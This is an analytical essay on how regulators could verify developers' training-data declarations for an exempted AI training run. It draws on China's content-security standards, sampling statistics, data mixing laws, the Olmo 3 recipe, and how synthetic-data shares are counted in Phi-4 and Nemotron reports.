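Two further risks, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. The developer's list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords has to cover only the first two groups of risks, with at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the other standard as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. CSET notes that safety in the draft includes both physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

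The list of 31 risks does not include biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking. A developer could probably include every published paper on how viruses spread and still pass, but would fail with a collection of essays against one-party rule. Officials might stretch "endangering national security" to cover weapons research, but the standard has no test for such material.

In the 2024 document, TC260 told developers to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no limit on such material in the training data. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped that reference, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. The final list of risks does not include it either.

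### What developers file, and who reads it

Providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and a filing before launch. In practice this covers most public chatbots and image generators. The Guangzhou municipal government's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists information on training data among the required material, along with the assessment report, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. The provincial cyberspace office reviews the documents and tests the model, then passes the application to the national CAC for a second review. The public can see a list of approved services and their filing numbers, but not the information on training data. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported 346 filed services at the end of March 2025, and AppInChina's *The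 Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* counts 988 fully filed services by 30 June 2026.

The Guangzhou guide doesn't specify what developers must disclose about their data. Peking University's internal form for university projects, the *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), shows what one Chinese institution collects, although the regulator's form may differ. Project leaders state whether they used open-source, self-collected or commercial data. They give the number of tokens and gigabytes of Chinese text, English text and code, the number of images, and the hours of video and audio. They must also name every foreign open-source dataset they used, such as Common Crawl.

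A reader of this form could calculate the share of code in the text data, which the three size ranges in the EU template do not allow. But the form has no entries for mathematics, science or synthetic data, or for the number of passes over the data.

GB/T 45652 requires more detailed records. Developers must keep the addresses of the websites they used, the names of outside datasets and the contracts for them. For AI-generated data used in fine-tuning, they must record the provider and version of the AI service and when they obtained the data. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra left some of those versions unclear. Developers must also check that fine-tuning data matches the purpose of the fine-tuning, a check that would suit an exemption for a medical model.

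The main weakness is that developers do the checking. They may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody does. The 2024 document requires at least three responsible managers to sign the report, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can train on banned data and conceal it. The two national standards are only recommended, and CSET's introduction to GB/T 45654 questions how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry.

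The CAC can check the result because it tests each model before release. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes several rounds of testing and further fine-tuning until the CAC is satisfied. According to the technology company NetEase, provincial offices often expect better scores than the standard requires.

Alibaba argued in 2024 that regulators should control training data less and outputs more. This makes sense for political content, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned subject satisfies the censor. The argument is less convincing for dangerous knowledge, because users may find a way around the refusals, and anyone who can download the model may be able to remove them.

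The CAC's review comes after training, so the check on each source before collection would suit an exempted run better. An authority could ask for the results of that check with the exemption application.

### What 4,000 items can show

A random sample is good for measuring common things. If 4% of a sample of 4,000 items fail, the true share is very likely between 3.4% and 4.6%, whatever the size of the corpus. An inspector could use the same number of items to check a domain mix. If the developer truthfully declared 25% code, the sample would usually contain between 23.7% and 26.3% code. The inspector would have to pick random tokens and look at the documents they came from, because picking random documents would give too little weight to long ones.

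Rare things are much harder to find. Let *p* be the share of documents that are dangerous and *n* the number that the inspector reads. Each document has a probability of 1 − *p* of being harmless, so the probability of finding no dangerous ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector needs this to be no more than 0.05. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* has to be about 3:

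n ≈ 3 / p

| Share of dangerous documents | Random documents needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.075% | 4,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |
| One in ten million | 30 million |

China's manual check is therefore large enough to find content that makes up about 0.075% of the corpus, or one document in 1,333. If the content makes up only one document in ten million, a sample of 4,000 has a 0.04% chance of including any of it. Finding it as reliably would require a sample of 30 million documents, which at one minute each would take 500,000 hours to read, or 250 people working for a year.

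The run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would train on about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 1.8 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. One in ten million of those documents would be 180. If an inspector read 4,000 random documents and found nothing dangerous, the result would still be consistent with up to 0.075% of the corpus, or 1.35 million documents, being dangerous.

### Limits for an exempted run

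A percentage limit like China's would be almost useless against such rare material. The automatic check's 2% allowance would let this corpus contain 36 million bad documents, 200,000 times as many as the 180 in the example. The authority could lower the limit to one in ten million, but inspectors could not confirm by hand sampling that a developer had met it, even with the full access to the corpus that MIRI's draft would give them.

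Sampling works better if the dangerous documents are concentrated in a few sources. Suppose all 180 are on one website with 10,000 pages. They make up 1.8% of the site, which is within China's 5% limit, but an inspector would need to read only about 170 random pages to have a 95% chance of finding one. Inspectors couldn't do this for every site in a crawl of 5 million, but with a list of sources they could start with virology journals and laboratory manuals. This is a good reason for declarations to name sources. For dangerous subjects, the authority could also ban particular sources instead of setting a percentage.

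Automatic classifiers make it possible to check every document, so rarity no longer means that a check will miss the material by chance. But classifiers make mistakes, and when the target is rare the mistakes can greatly outnumber the real finds. Take a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of dangerous documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In the corpus of 1.8 billion documents it would

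- catch 162 of the 180 dangerous documents,
- miss 18, and
- flag about 1.8 million harmless documents, or 11,000 for each dangerous one.

The pass rate would be 99.9% with or without the dangerous documents, so an official could learn almost nothing from it. The share of flagged documents would mainly reflect how often the classifier was wrong, and a developer could meet a limit on that share by choosing a classifier that flagged less.

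The same classifier could still be useful as a filter. A developer could delete everything it flagged, unread, and lose only 0.1% of the documents. The loss might be greater for a medical model, because many of the harmless documents flagged would probably be about biology or medicine.

The 18 missed documents would be even harder to find by sampling, since they would make up one in 100 million of the remaining documents. An inspector would need to read about 300 million random documents to have a 95% chance of finding one. Testing the classifier itself would be far easier. The authority could assemble 300 dangerous documents that the developer had never seen and run the classifier on them. By the same formula, if it caught all 300, officials could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of documents like these. The result would provide little evidence about documents unlike the test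 set, such as papers in another language, so the authority would need separate tests for those. A declaration could then state which classifier the developer used, how much of the corpus it scanned, and its measured rates of misses and false alarms.

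## Domain mix: what a fully published recipe shows about capability

A sample of 4,000 items is enough to check a declared domain mix to within a percentage point or two, so this field would be among the easiest to verify. It is worth requiring only if officials can learn something from it about the finished model. Most developers keep their mixes secret, so the best evidence comes from fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code along with the model.

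Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, is especially well documented. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and lists how much text the team collected from each source and how much it used. Developers of newer open models have published recipes too. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a model with 16 billion parameters whose developers released the data mixture for each stage of training. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers of Soofi S promise exact figures for every source and estimate that outsiders could rebuild about 99% of the mixture, since all of it except one licensed corpus is publicly available.

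### The Olmo 3 recipe

Olmo 3's pretraining data, called Dolma 3 Mix, comes from six sources. The "collected" figures are for text that survived cleaning.

| Source | Tokens collected | Tokens used | Share of collected | Share of mix | Used ÷ collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
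| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX formulas | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The team trained the model on the code about three times and on the mathematical web pages about four and a half times. It avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times, because further repeats add little. An official who saw only the collected data would think mathematical web pages made up 0.4% of the training, when their real share was seven times as high.

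The figure of 0.55 for web pages is an average. The team dropped weaker pages altogether and repeated some of the best ones.

The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, text in other languages and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. Software then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, which gave the team 480 groups to weight separately.

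The mix also changed during training:

| Stage | Tokens, 7B model | Tokens, 32B model | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 5.5 trillion | The six sources above |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | Two parallel runs of 100 billion, then merged | Code, mathematics, general knowledge questions, instructions and worked reasoning |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 100 billion | Long documents, especially academic PDFs |

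Midtraining adds less than 2% to the 7B model's tokens, but it matters more than its size suggests. The team kept question-and-answer data and similar exercises out of pretraining, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test scores. The contents of midtraining could be hard to see in a declaration that combined all the stages. If a fifth of the midtraining tokens were chemistry problems, for example, they would make up only 0.3% of the whole run.

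### Predicting results from a mix

No developer can afford to train a large model on every possible mix. Instead, researchers train many small models on different mixes and fit a formula to the results, called a data mixing law. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, give several versions, including an exponential one from Ye and colleagues:

Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁h₁ + tᵢ₂h₂ + …)

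Here exp(x) means *e* raised to the power x, and the other terms are:

- Lᵢ is the model's loss on unseen text from domain i, such as code.
- h₁, h₂ and so on are the shares of the domains in the training data, which add up to 1.
- cᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mix does not affect.
- kᵢ sets the size of the part that does change.
- tᵢⱼ measures how much training on domain j helps with domain i. A more negative number means more help.

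Suppose there are two domains, web text and code, and researchers have fitted these invented values:

L(code) = 0.6 + 1.5 × exp(−0.2 × web share − 2.0 × code share)

L(web) = 2.2 + 1.0 × exp(−1.0 × web share − 0.3 × code share)

With 30% code, the exponent in the first formula is −0.2 × 0.7 − 2.0 × 0.3 = −0.74. Since exp(−0.74) is about 0.477, the loss on code is 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.477, or about 1.32. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

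| Code share | Loss on code | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.63 | 2.59 |
| 30% | 1.32 | 2.65 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.72 |

Raising the share of code in the training data from 10% to 30% lowers the loss on code by 0.31, and raising it from 30% to 50% lowers the loss by only another 0.22. Each increase makes the model slightly worse at web text.

The best mix depends on what the developer wants. If code and web text matter equally, the mix with 50% code has the lowest average loss of the three. If web text counts for 90% of the average, the mix with 10% code is best. An unusual mix is therefore a clue to the developer's purpose. For example, an applicant for a medical exemption would need to explain why 40% of its data was code.

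Dai and Zheng suggest that domains affect each other because a model can learn only a limited number of skills. Most domains have basic skills in common, such as grammar and simple arithmetic, but also have their own specialised skills, which compete for the remaining space. Raising a domain's share of the training data gives its skills an advantage.

### How accurate the predictions are

The exponential law fits small experiments well. *Aioli* (2024) tested it in six data settings and found that it explained 99.1% of the variation in loss on average. The mean squared error was 0.00089, or a typical error of about 0.03 in the loss. In the example above, moving from 10% to 30% code changed the loss on code by ten times that much, so a formula this accurate could easily rank the mixes. But these errors come from fitting the formula to models already trained, and a forecast for a much larger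 model could be further off.

An error of 0.03 also looks larger when compared with the rate of progress at the frontier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, covers 13 OpenAI models tested on the same unseen code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the slower pace, 0.03 is more than a year of progress. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but a formula that is good at choosing between two mixes could still fail to distinguish last year's frontier model from this year's.

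The Olmo team used a related method to choose its mix. It trained about five small models per domain, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens each. For each kind of task, it then fitted a formula that predicted performance from the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. The approach builds on earlier work such as RegMix (2024). The chosen mix produced better test results than the natural proportions of the collected data. This shows that small models can help find a better recipe, but it doesn't show how accurately they can predict a large model's scores.

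For some tests, the Olmo team measured how well the models predicted the text of the answers instead of trying to predict scores directly, because models this small often do no better than guessing. The measure, bits per byte, is similar to the loss but is calculated per byte of text instead of per token.

Dai and Zheng report that their law fits better than earlier ones with fewer adjustable numbers, and that coefficients from smaller models helped them find very effective mixes for larger ones. They measure accuracy by mean relative error, the average error as a fraction of the true loss. In a test on artificial data, this error stayed low even when domains shared up to 40% of the specialised skills that the theory assumes are separate. The law predicts only loss, however, and they point out that it is not obvious how to translate a domain's loss into performance on actual tasks.

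The exponential law above also applies only to one model size and one amount of training. *BiMix* (2024) combines a domain's share with the number of training steps, and some newer laws include model size as well. To use these laws, an official would need those figures along with the mix.

### The same label can hide very different data

More than three quarters of Dolma 3 Mix is labeled simply as web pages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives credit for domain composition only if the description is more specific than "internet data". Olmo's 24 topics would show officials much more clearly what the pages cover. But a model can still learn much more from one set of pages than from another on the same topic.

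Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how large such differences can be. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the results on ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the period, meaning that a model trained on the 2019 data would need about 12 times as much compute to match one trained on the 2025 data. Better model designs improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold.

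A declaration of "100% web text" would be true of both OpenWebText, the oldest dataset, and UltraFineWeb, one of the newest. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on crawls of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out pages likely to improve a model.

Most of the gain presumably comes from which pages the datasets include and how cleanly the text was extracted. Dataset size probably explains little of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so training didn't require repeating the older data.

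The experiment covers only pretraining, and its result may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste. Larger models may do better with more text, even of lower average quality, since a developer who filters too strictly would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times.

Other domains have the same problem. The code in Dolma 3 Mix comes from a collection filtered for educational value, and the mathematical pages had to score at least 3 on a quality scale. Another developer's "7% code" might be a random selection from GitHub, including unfinished projects and automatically generated files.

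"Quality" also depends on who defines it. Olmo's web classifier was trained with chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so it favours pages that resemble helpful answers. A developer could train a similar classifier to favour laboratory protocols and truthfully describe the result as high-quality scientific text. For any large domain, a declaration should name the classifier, describe its training examples and give the cut-off score.

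### Data, algorithms and compute

Better data is one of several reasons why compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They then combined the scale with estimates of training compute to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better software. They found that each year, developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability.

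At that rate, in about two years and seven months, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft's whitelist of training techniques could slow the decline. Ho and colleagues' method divides progress only between compute and software, so better data presumably counts as software.

Patel and Han's experiment separates data from model design but finds much slower progress. Their two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, slightly less than a doubling each year. Scale may explain part of the gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little for small models and become more valuable as training grows. His made-up example is a design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. An experiment at 10¹⁹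 FLOP would miss most of that benefit and so overstate data's share of the progress.

Developers' accounts are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the modest compute behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

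None of these sources shows how much frontier progress comes from data alone, but the small-scale evidence suggests it could be a large part. That is a good reason to ask about data. However, Patel and Han's models got better mainly because developers extracted and selected web text more skilfully, which the percentages in a domain mix do not record.

### Relative strengths, overall level and dangerous thresholds

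The evidence supports using a domain mix to predict what a model will be relatively good at after pretraining. If two models differ only in that one was trained on three times as much code, that model will very probably predict code better. The mixing laws fit this pattern closely, and the Olmo team relied on it to build a competitive model. For an exempted run, such predictions help in choosing which tests to run first. They are less reliable after post-training, which can add skills that the pretraining mix did not emphasise.

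A domain mix is a poor guide to a model's overall capability. The two sizes of Olmo 3 used the same pretraining mix, so an official could not tell them apart from their domain shares. By the compute formula, however, the 7B model took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP and the 32B model about 1.06 × 10²⁴. Under MIRI's draft, the smaller model would need approval, while the larger would be just over the limit and illegal without a carveout.

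Even knowing the model's size doesn't settle the matter, as some of Ettinger and colleagues' test results show:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v3) | Factual questions (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 Instruct, 32B | 0.9 | 10.6 | 37.2 |
| Apertus Instruct, 70B | 0.1 | 9.7 | 33.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | 78.1 | 83.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 70.9 | 90.2 | 30.7 |

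Olmo 2 and Olmo 3.1 are the same size and were pretrained on largely the same types of source, but Olmo 2 scored 0.9 in competition mathematics and Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1. Much of the difference probably comes from Olmo 3.1's training to reason step by step before it answers, although its pretraining and midtraining data had also improved. Olmo 3.1 did worse than Olmo 2 on factual questions. The number of training tokens is not a reliable guide to capability either. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3.1, but the two have similar scores.

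The same thing happens with commercial models. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different texts and the tests used different settings, so small gaps may mean little. But if loss can't reliably rank models by capability, a domain mix that only helps predict loss will rank them less reliably still.

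No experiment described here supports using a domain mix to predict when a model will become dangerous. The Olmo tests cover subjects such as mathematics, code and general knowledge, and small models can't carry out the long, difficult projects that would worry an authority. If a 30-million-parameter model fails to plan a laboratory procedure, officials learn nothing about whether a model a thousand times larger would succeed.

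Theory also gives a reason to expect trouble. Dai and Zheng build on a theory in which training data contains many separate skills, a few common and most rare. A model learns them from most to least common until it runs out of capacity. If the frequency of the skill ranked *k* is proportional to *k* to the power −1.5, the loss from unlearned skills is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of skills learned. If a model with no skills has a loss 100 above the minimum, a model with 1,000 skills is 3.2 above it and one with 2,000 is 2.2 above it. The second thousand skills barely change the loss, but one of them could be the ability to make a virus more infectious. A developer could add all of them by training a larger model on the same mix.

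Real models don't learn this neatly. A very large share of virology data would still be a good reason to worry, but a small share is weaker evidence of safety, because a large enough model may learn rare material too. Post-training can also draw more capability from what a model has learned. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, an official could approve a harmless-looking pretraining mix and still miss post-training, the stage that matters most.

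### What officials would need beside the mix

Model size and token count come first, because the mixing laws need both to forecast a loss. Developers should give the total number of parameters and the number used per token, which for Instella-MoE are 16 billion and 2.8 billion. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) recounts the code in Dolma 3 Mix with a different tokenizer and gets 521 billion tokens, while Ettinger and colleagues list 409 billion.

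For each source, the declaration should separate distinct tokens from repeats. Olmo's 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages are about 34 billion distinct tokens repeated several times, and a model would probably learn more from 152 billion different ones. The declaration should also list the training stages in order, each with its own mix, because a single total would hide a small but influential set of exercises near the end.

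A reference model would help officials interpret all these numbers. The authority could take a small model design and train it twice with the same code, once on a sample of the applicant's data and once on a known recipe. Any difference in the results would then come from the data. The Olmo team has published a sample of about 157 billion tokens with nearly the same proportions as its full mix, which would make a convenient standard. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on it takes

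C ≈ 6 × 10⁹ × 1.57 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

MIRI estimates that 16 H100 chips can do 10²² FLOP in about a week, so this would take them around 16 hours. If the applicant's data produced a much better model than the Olmo sample, officials would know that the compute figure understated what the run could achieve. They could also compare the two models subject by subject. An unexpected advantage in biology would be a reason to question the applicant, even if the declared share of biology was small. Officials could not infer from the comparison how large the advantage would be in the full run, because of the scale effects that Davidson describes.

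The same approach could handle changes to an approved run. When the Olmo team added a source, it kept the proportions of the existing mix fixed, treated the whole mix as one domain and tested it against the new material. With only two domains to weigh, about ten tiny models are enough. MIRI's draft doesn't define what counts as a small change, and an authority could use this method to decide.

Officials would also need a shared test set, since each company now measures loss on its own text. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a suitable set fairly easily. They also warn that developers could manipulate the measure. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the training code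 and datasets to catch subtler manipulation.

The authority could ask the applicant to forecast the model's loss on a shared test set at several points in the run, then compare each forecast with the measured loss of a copy saved at that point. A loss much lower than forecast would suggest that the data or the algorithm was better than the declaration implied, and officials could pause the run while there was still time to test the model.

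## Synthetic data and small datasets: shares that mislead

Developers don't agree on what counts as synthetic data, so two of them could train on the same corpus and honestly declare shares of 12% and 45%. Even an agreed figure would be hard to interpret, because learning from rewritten web pages is very different from learning from a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems. Some datasets that change a model's behaviour are so small that their share of the training tokens would round to zero.

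### What counts as synthetic

The term could cover four kinds of text:

- text that a model writes from little more than a topic, such as a textbook chapter about enzymes
- web pages that a model rewrites in clearer prose or turns into questions and answers
- a stronger model's answers to problems, which the new model learns to imitate
- the new model's own attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning

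Many documents contain both human and synthetic text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft collected tens of millions of problems from websites and existing datasets. Many lacked accurate answers, so the team had a model write new ones and used majority voting to make them more accurate. In these documents, a person wrote the question and a model wrote the answer.

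Text cleaned by a model is another borderline case. NVIDIA used Phi-4 to remove clutter from web pages about programming while keeping the code, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). NVIDIA lists the cleaned text among its synthetic datasets, although people wrote nearly all of it.

ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* explains that the EU template counts AI feedback in reinforcement learning as synthetic data. The template excludes cleaning and enriching, so NVIDIA's code pages would not count, but it is unclear whether rewritten pages would. Because the template doesn't require amounts, this ambiguity matters mainly to developers who used AI only for rewriting. It would affect almost all developers if they had to declare percentages.

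### One corpus, several shares

Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters from December 2024, shows how much the method of counting matters. Abdin and colleagues give both the number of distinct tokens and the share of training for each kind of data:

| Data | Distinct tokens | Share of distinct tokens | Share of training tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 1.3 trillion | 40% | 15% | 1.2 |
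| Web pages rewritten by a model | 290 billion | 9% | 15% | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 290 billion | 9% | 40% | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 820 billion | 25% | 20% | 2.4 |
| Papers, books and similar sources | 580 billion | 18% | 10% | 1.7 |

If it counted no code as synthetic, Microsoft could have declared a synthetic share of 9% or 18% of the distinct tokens, depending on whether it counted rewritten pages. For training tokens, the figures are 40% and 55%. The true shares are higher because some of the code is synthetic too, but the report doesn't separate synthetic code from the rest.

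NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, has 31.6 billion parameters and uses about 3.2 billion of them on each token. The model card, NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b* (2025), divides a dataset of 13.3 trillion tokens into categories. Adding them up in different ways gives these shares:

| What counts as synthetic | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with "synthetic" in the name | 5.47 trillion | 41% |
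| Those categories plus instruction-style examples | 5.96 trillion | 45% |
| The same, plus code pages cleaned by Phi-4 | 6.23 trillion | 47% |
| The 5.96 trillion, minus synthetic versions of English web and Wikipedia pages | 1.62 trillion | 12% |

A sentence in the card also gives NVIDIA's own figure of 3.53 trillion synthetic tokens out of 10.6 trillion, or 33%. That exactly matches the total of the synthetic and instruction-style categories for the previous model, Nemotron Nano 2, which the card lists in a separate column. NVIDIA apparently forgot to update the sentence. Adding up the same categories for the new model gives 45%, so an official who read only the sentence would underestimate the share by nearly 12 percentage points.

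The 45% is a share of the dataset, not of the training. NVIDIA trained the model on 25 trillion tokens, almost twice the size of the dataset, and gave the better sources more weight. The published data also differs slightly from the data used in training. After training had started, the team found that its quality filter had let through uninformative translated pages, and it removed about 10.6% of the tokens in that set before releasing it.

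NVIDIA's later report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), is more careful to state that the shares it gives for one run are planned sampling rates, not measured totals. But one of those shares, 10% of a 100-billion-token run, combines synthetic text with natural text in Indian languages, so a reader can't tell how much of it was synthetic.

Rewritten text makes up most of the synthetic text in some other recipes too. For Arcee's Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). A declaration should therefore list rewritten text separately.

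### What the share predicts

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran the largest controlled study of the question. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural data was unfiltered web text. A model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic data by rewriting some of the pages, either in a style like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters. The researchers varied the synthetic share and measured the loss on other English text.

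In the larger runs, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained only on web text. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text. Training only on textbook chapters did notably worse, and in small runs the best share of textbook chapters in the mix was often below 5%.

The best share of rewritten text was about 30%, though the finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The experiments also used small models and measured only loss, and better web text would have been harder to improve on.

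*It's All Training* (2026), a paper by Pleias and several universities, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its SYNTH dataset contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, all synthetic and based mostly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained a model with about 600 million parameters, Baguettotron-600M, on SYNTH and two otherwise identical models on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs. Baguettotron-600M scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions, even after the other two had extra training in answering questions.

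The two studies are compatible. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while the SYNTH team measured how well they answer questions, which is what SYNTH consists of. SYNTH's developers were also testing their own dataset, and they acknowledge that their models do much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. But both studies include models with a synthetic share of 100%, and these range from notably worse than models trained on web text to much better.

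The type of synthetic text does help predict a model's relative strengths. Microsoft trained an experimental model with 13 billion parameters on synthetic data alone and compared it with an earlier Phi model whose training data also included web pages. The new model scored 12.1 points higher in programming and 4.9 higher in mathematics, but 14.8 lower on trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the trivia deficit shrank to 7.7 points. An official could reasonably expect a model trained mostly on synthetic exercises to be better at reasoning than at recalling facts.

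### Which model wrote the data

Using a stronger model to rewrite text doesn't seem to help much beyond a certain point. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same web pages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each version. The 8-billion-parameter model's rewrites were consistently better training data than the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's rewrites were no better than the 8-billion model's, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse.

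Solving problems is different, because the answers demonstrate skills that the new model may lack. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smaller model then scored 72.6% on a 2024 competition mathematics test, AIME. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, it scored only 47%. Knowing that R1 had written the examples would have helped an official predict the outcome more than knowing only their share of the tokens.

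A model can still outperform the one that generated its training data. Much of Phi-4's synthetic data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (56.1 to 50.6) and competition mathematics (80.4 to 74.6). It scored far lower on short factual questions (3.0 to 39.4). Abdin and colleagues credit their data generation and post-training methods, which included checking answers and running code to see whether it worked. Training a model only on answers that pass such checks may give it better data than the generator's average output.

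For worked solutions, the name of the generating model is more informative than the share of the dataset they make up, though neither is a good guide to capability for rewritten pages without the original text. A declaration should list each generating model and what it did, as NVIDIA's documents mostly do. NVIDIA used Qwen3-30B-A3B to rewrite web pages but a much larger Qwen3 model to write graduate-level science questions and answer them step by step. The science set has 31.7 billion tokens, only 0.2% of the dataset.

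A list of generating models can also leave out the models they learned from. Phi-4 learned from GPT-4o and later cleaned code pages for Nemotron 3 Nano, so the Nemotron model has an indirect link to GPT-4o that its list of generators does not show. One of the two models that produced most of SYNTH learned from a "frontier LLM" that *It's All Training* doesn't name. An authority could ask developers to name at least the models that generated the data and the models those learned from.

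Some developers already have a reason to keep such records. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on synthetic data that NVIDIA made with Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that data has to follow conditions in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Officials could ask to see the records a developer keeps for this purpose.

### Source documents and hidden compute

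The documents used to generate synthetic data can be much easier to inspect than the data itself. SYNTH's source passages come to about 80 million tokens, a thousandth of the finished dataset, and two people could read them in a year.

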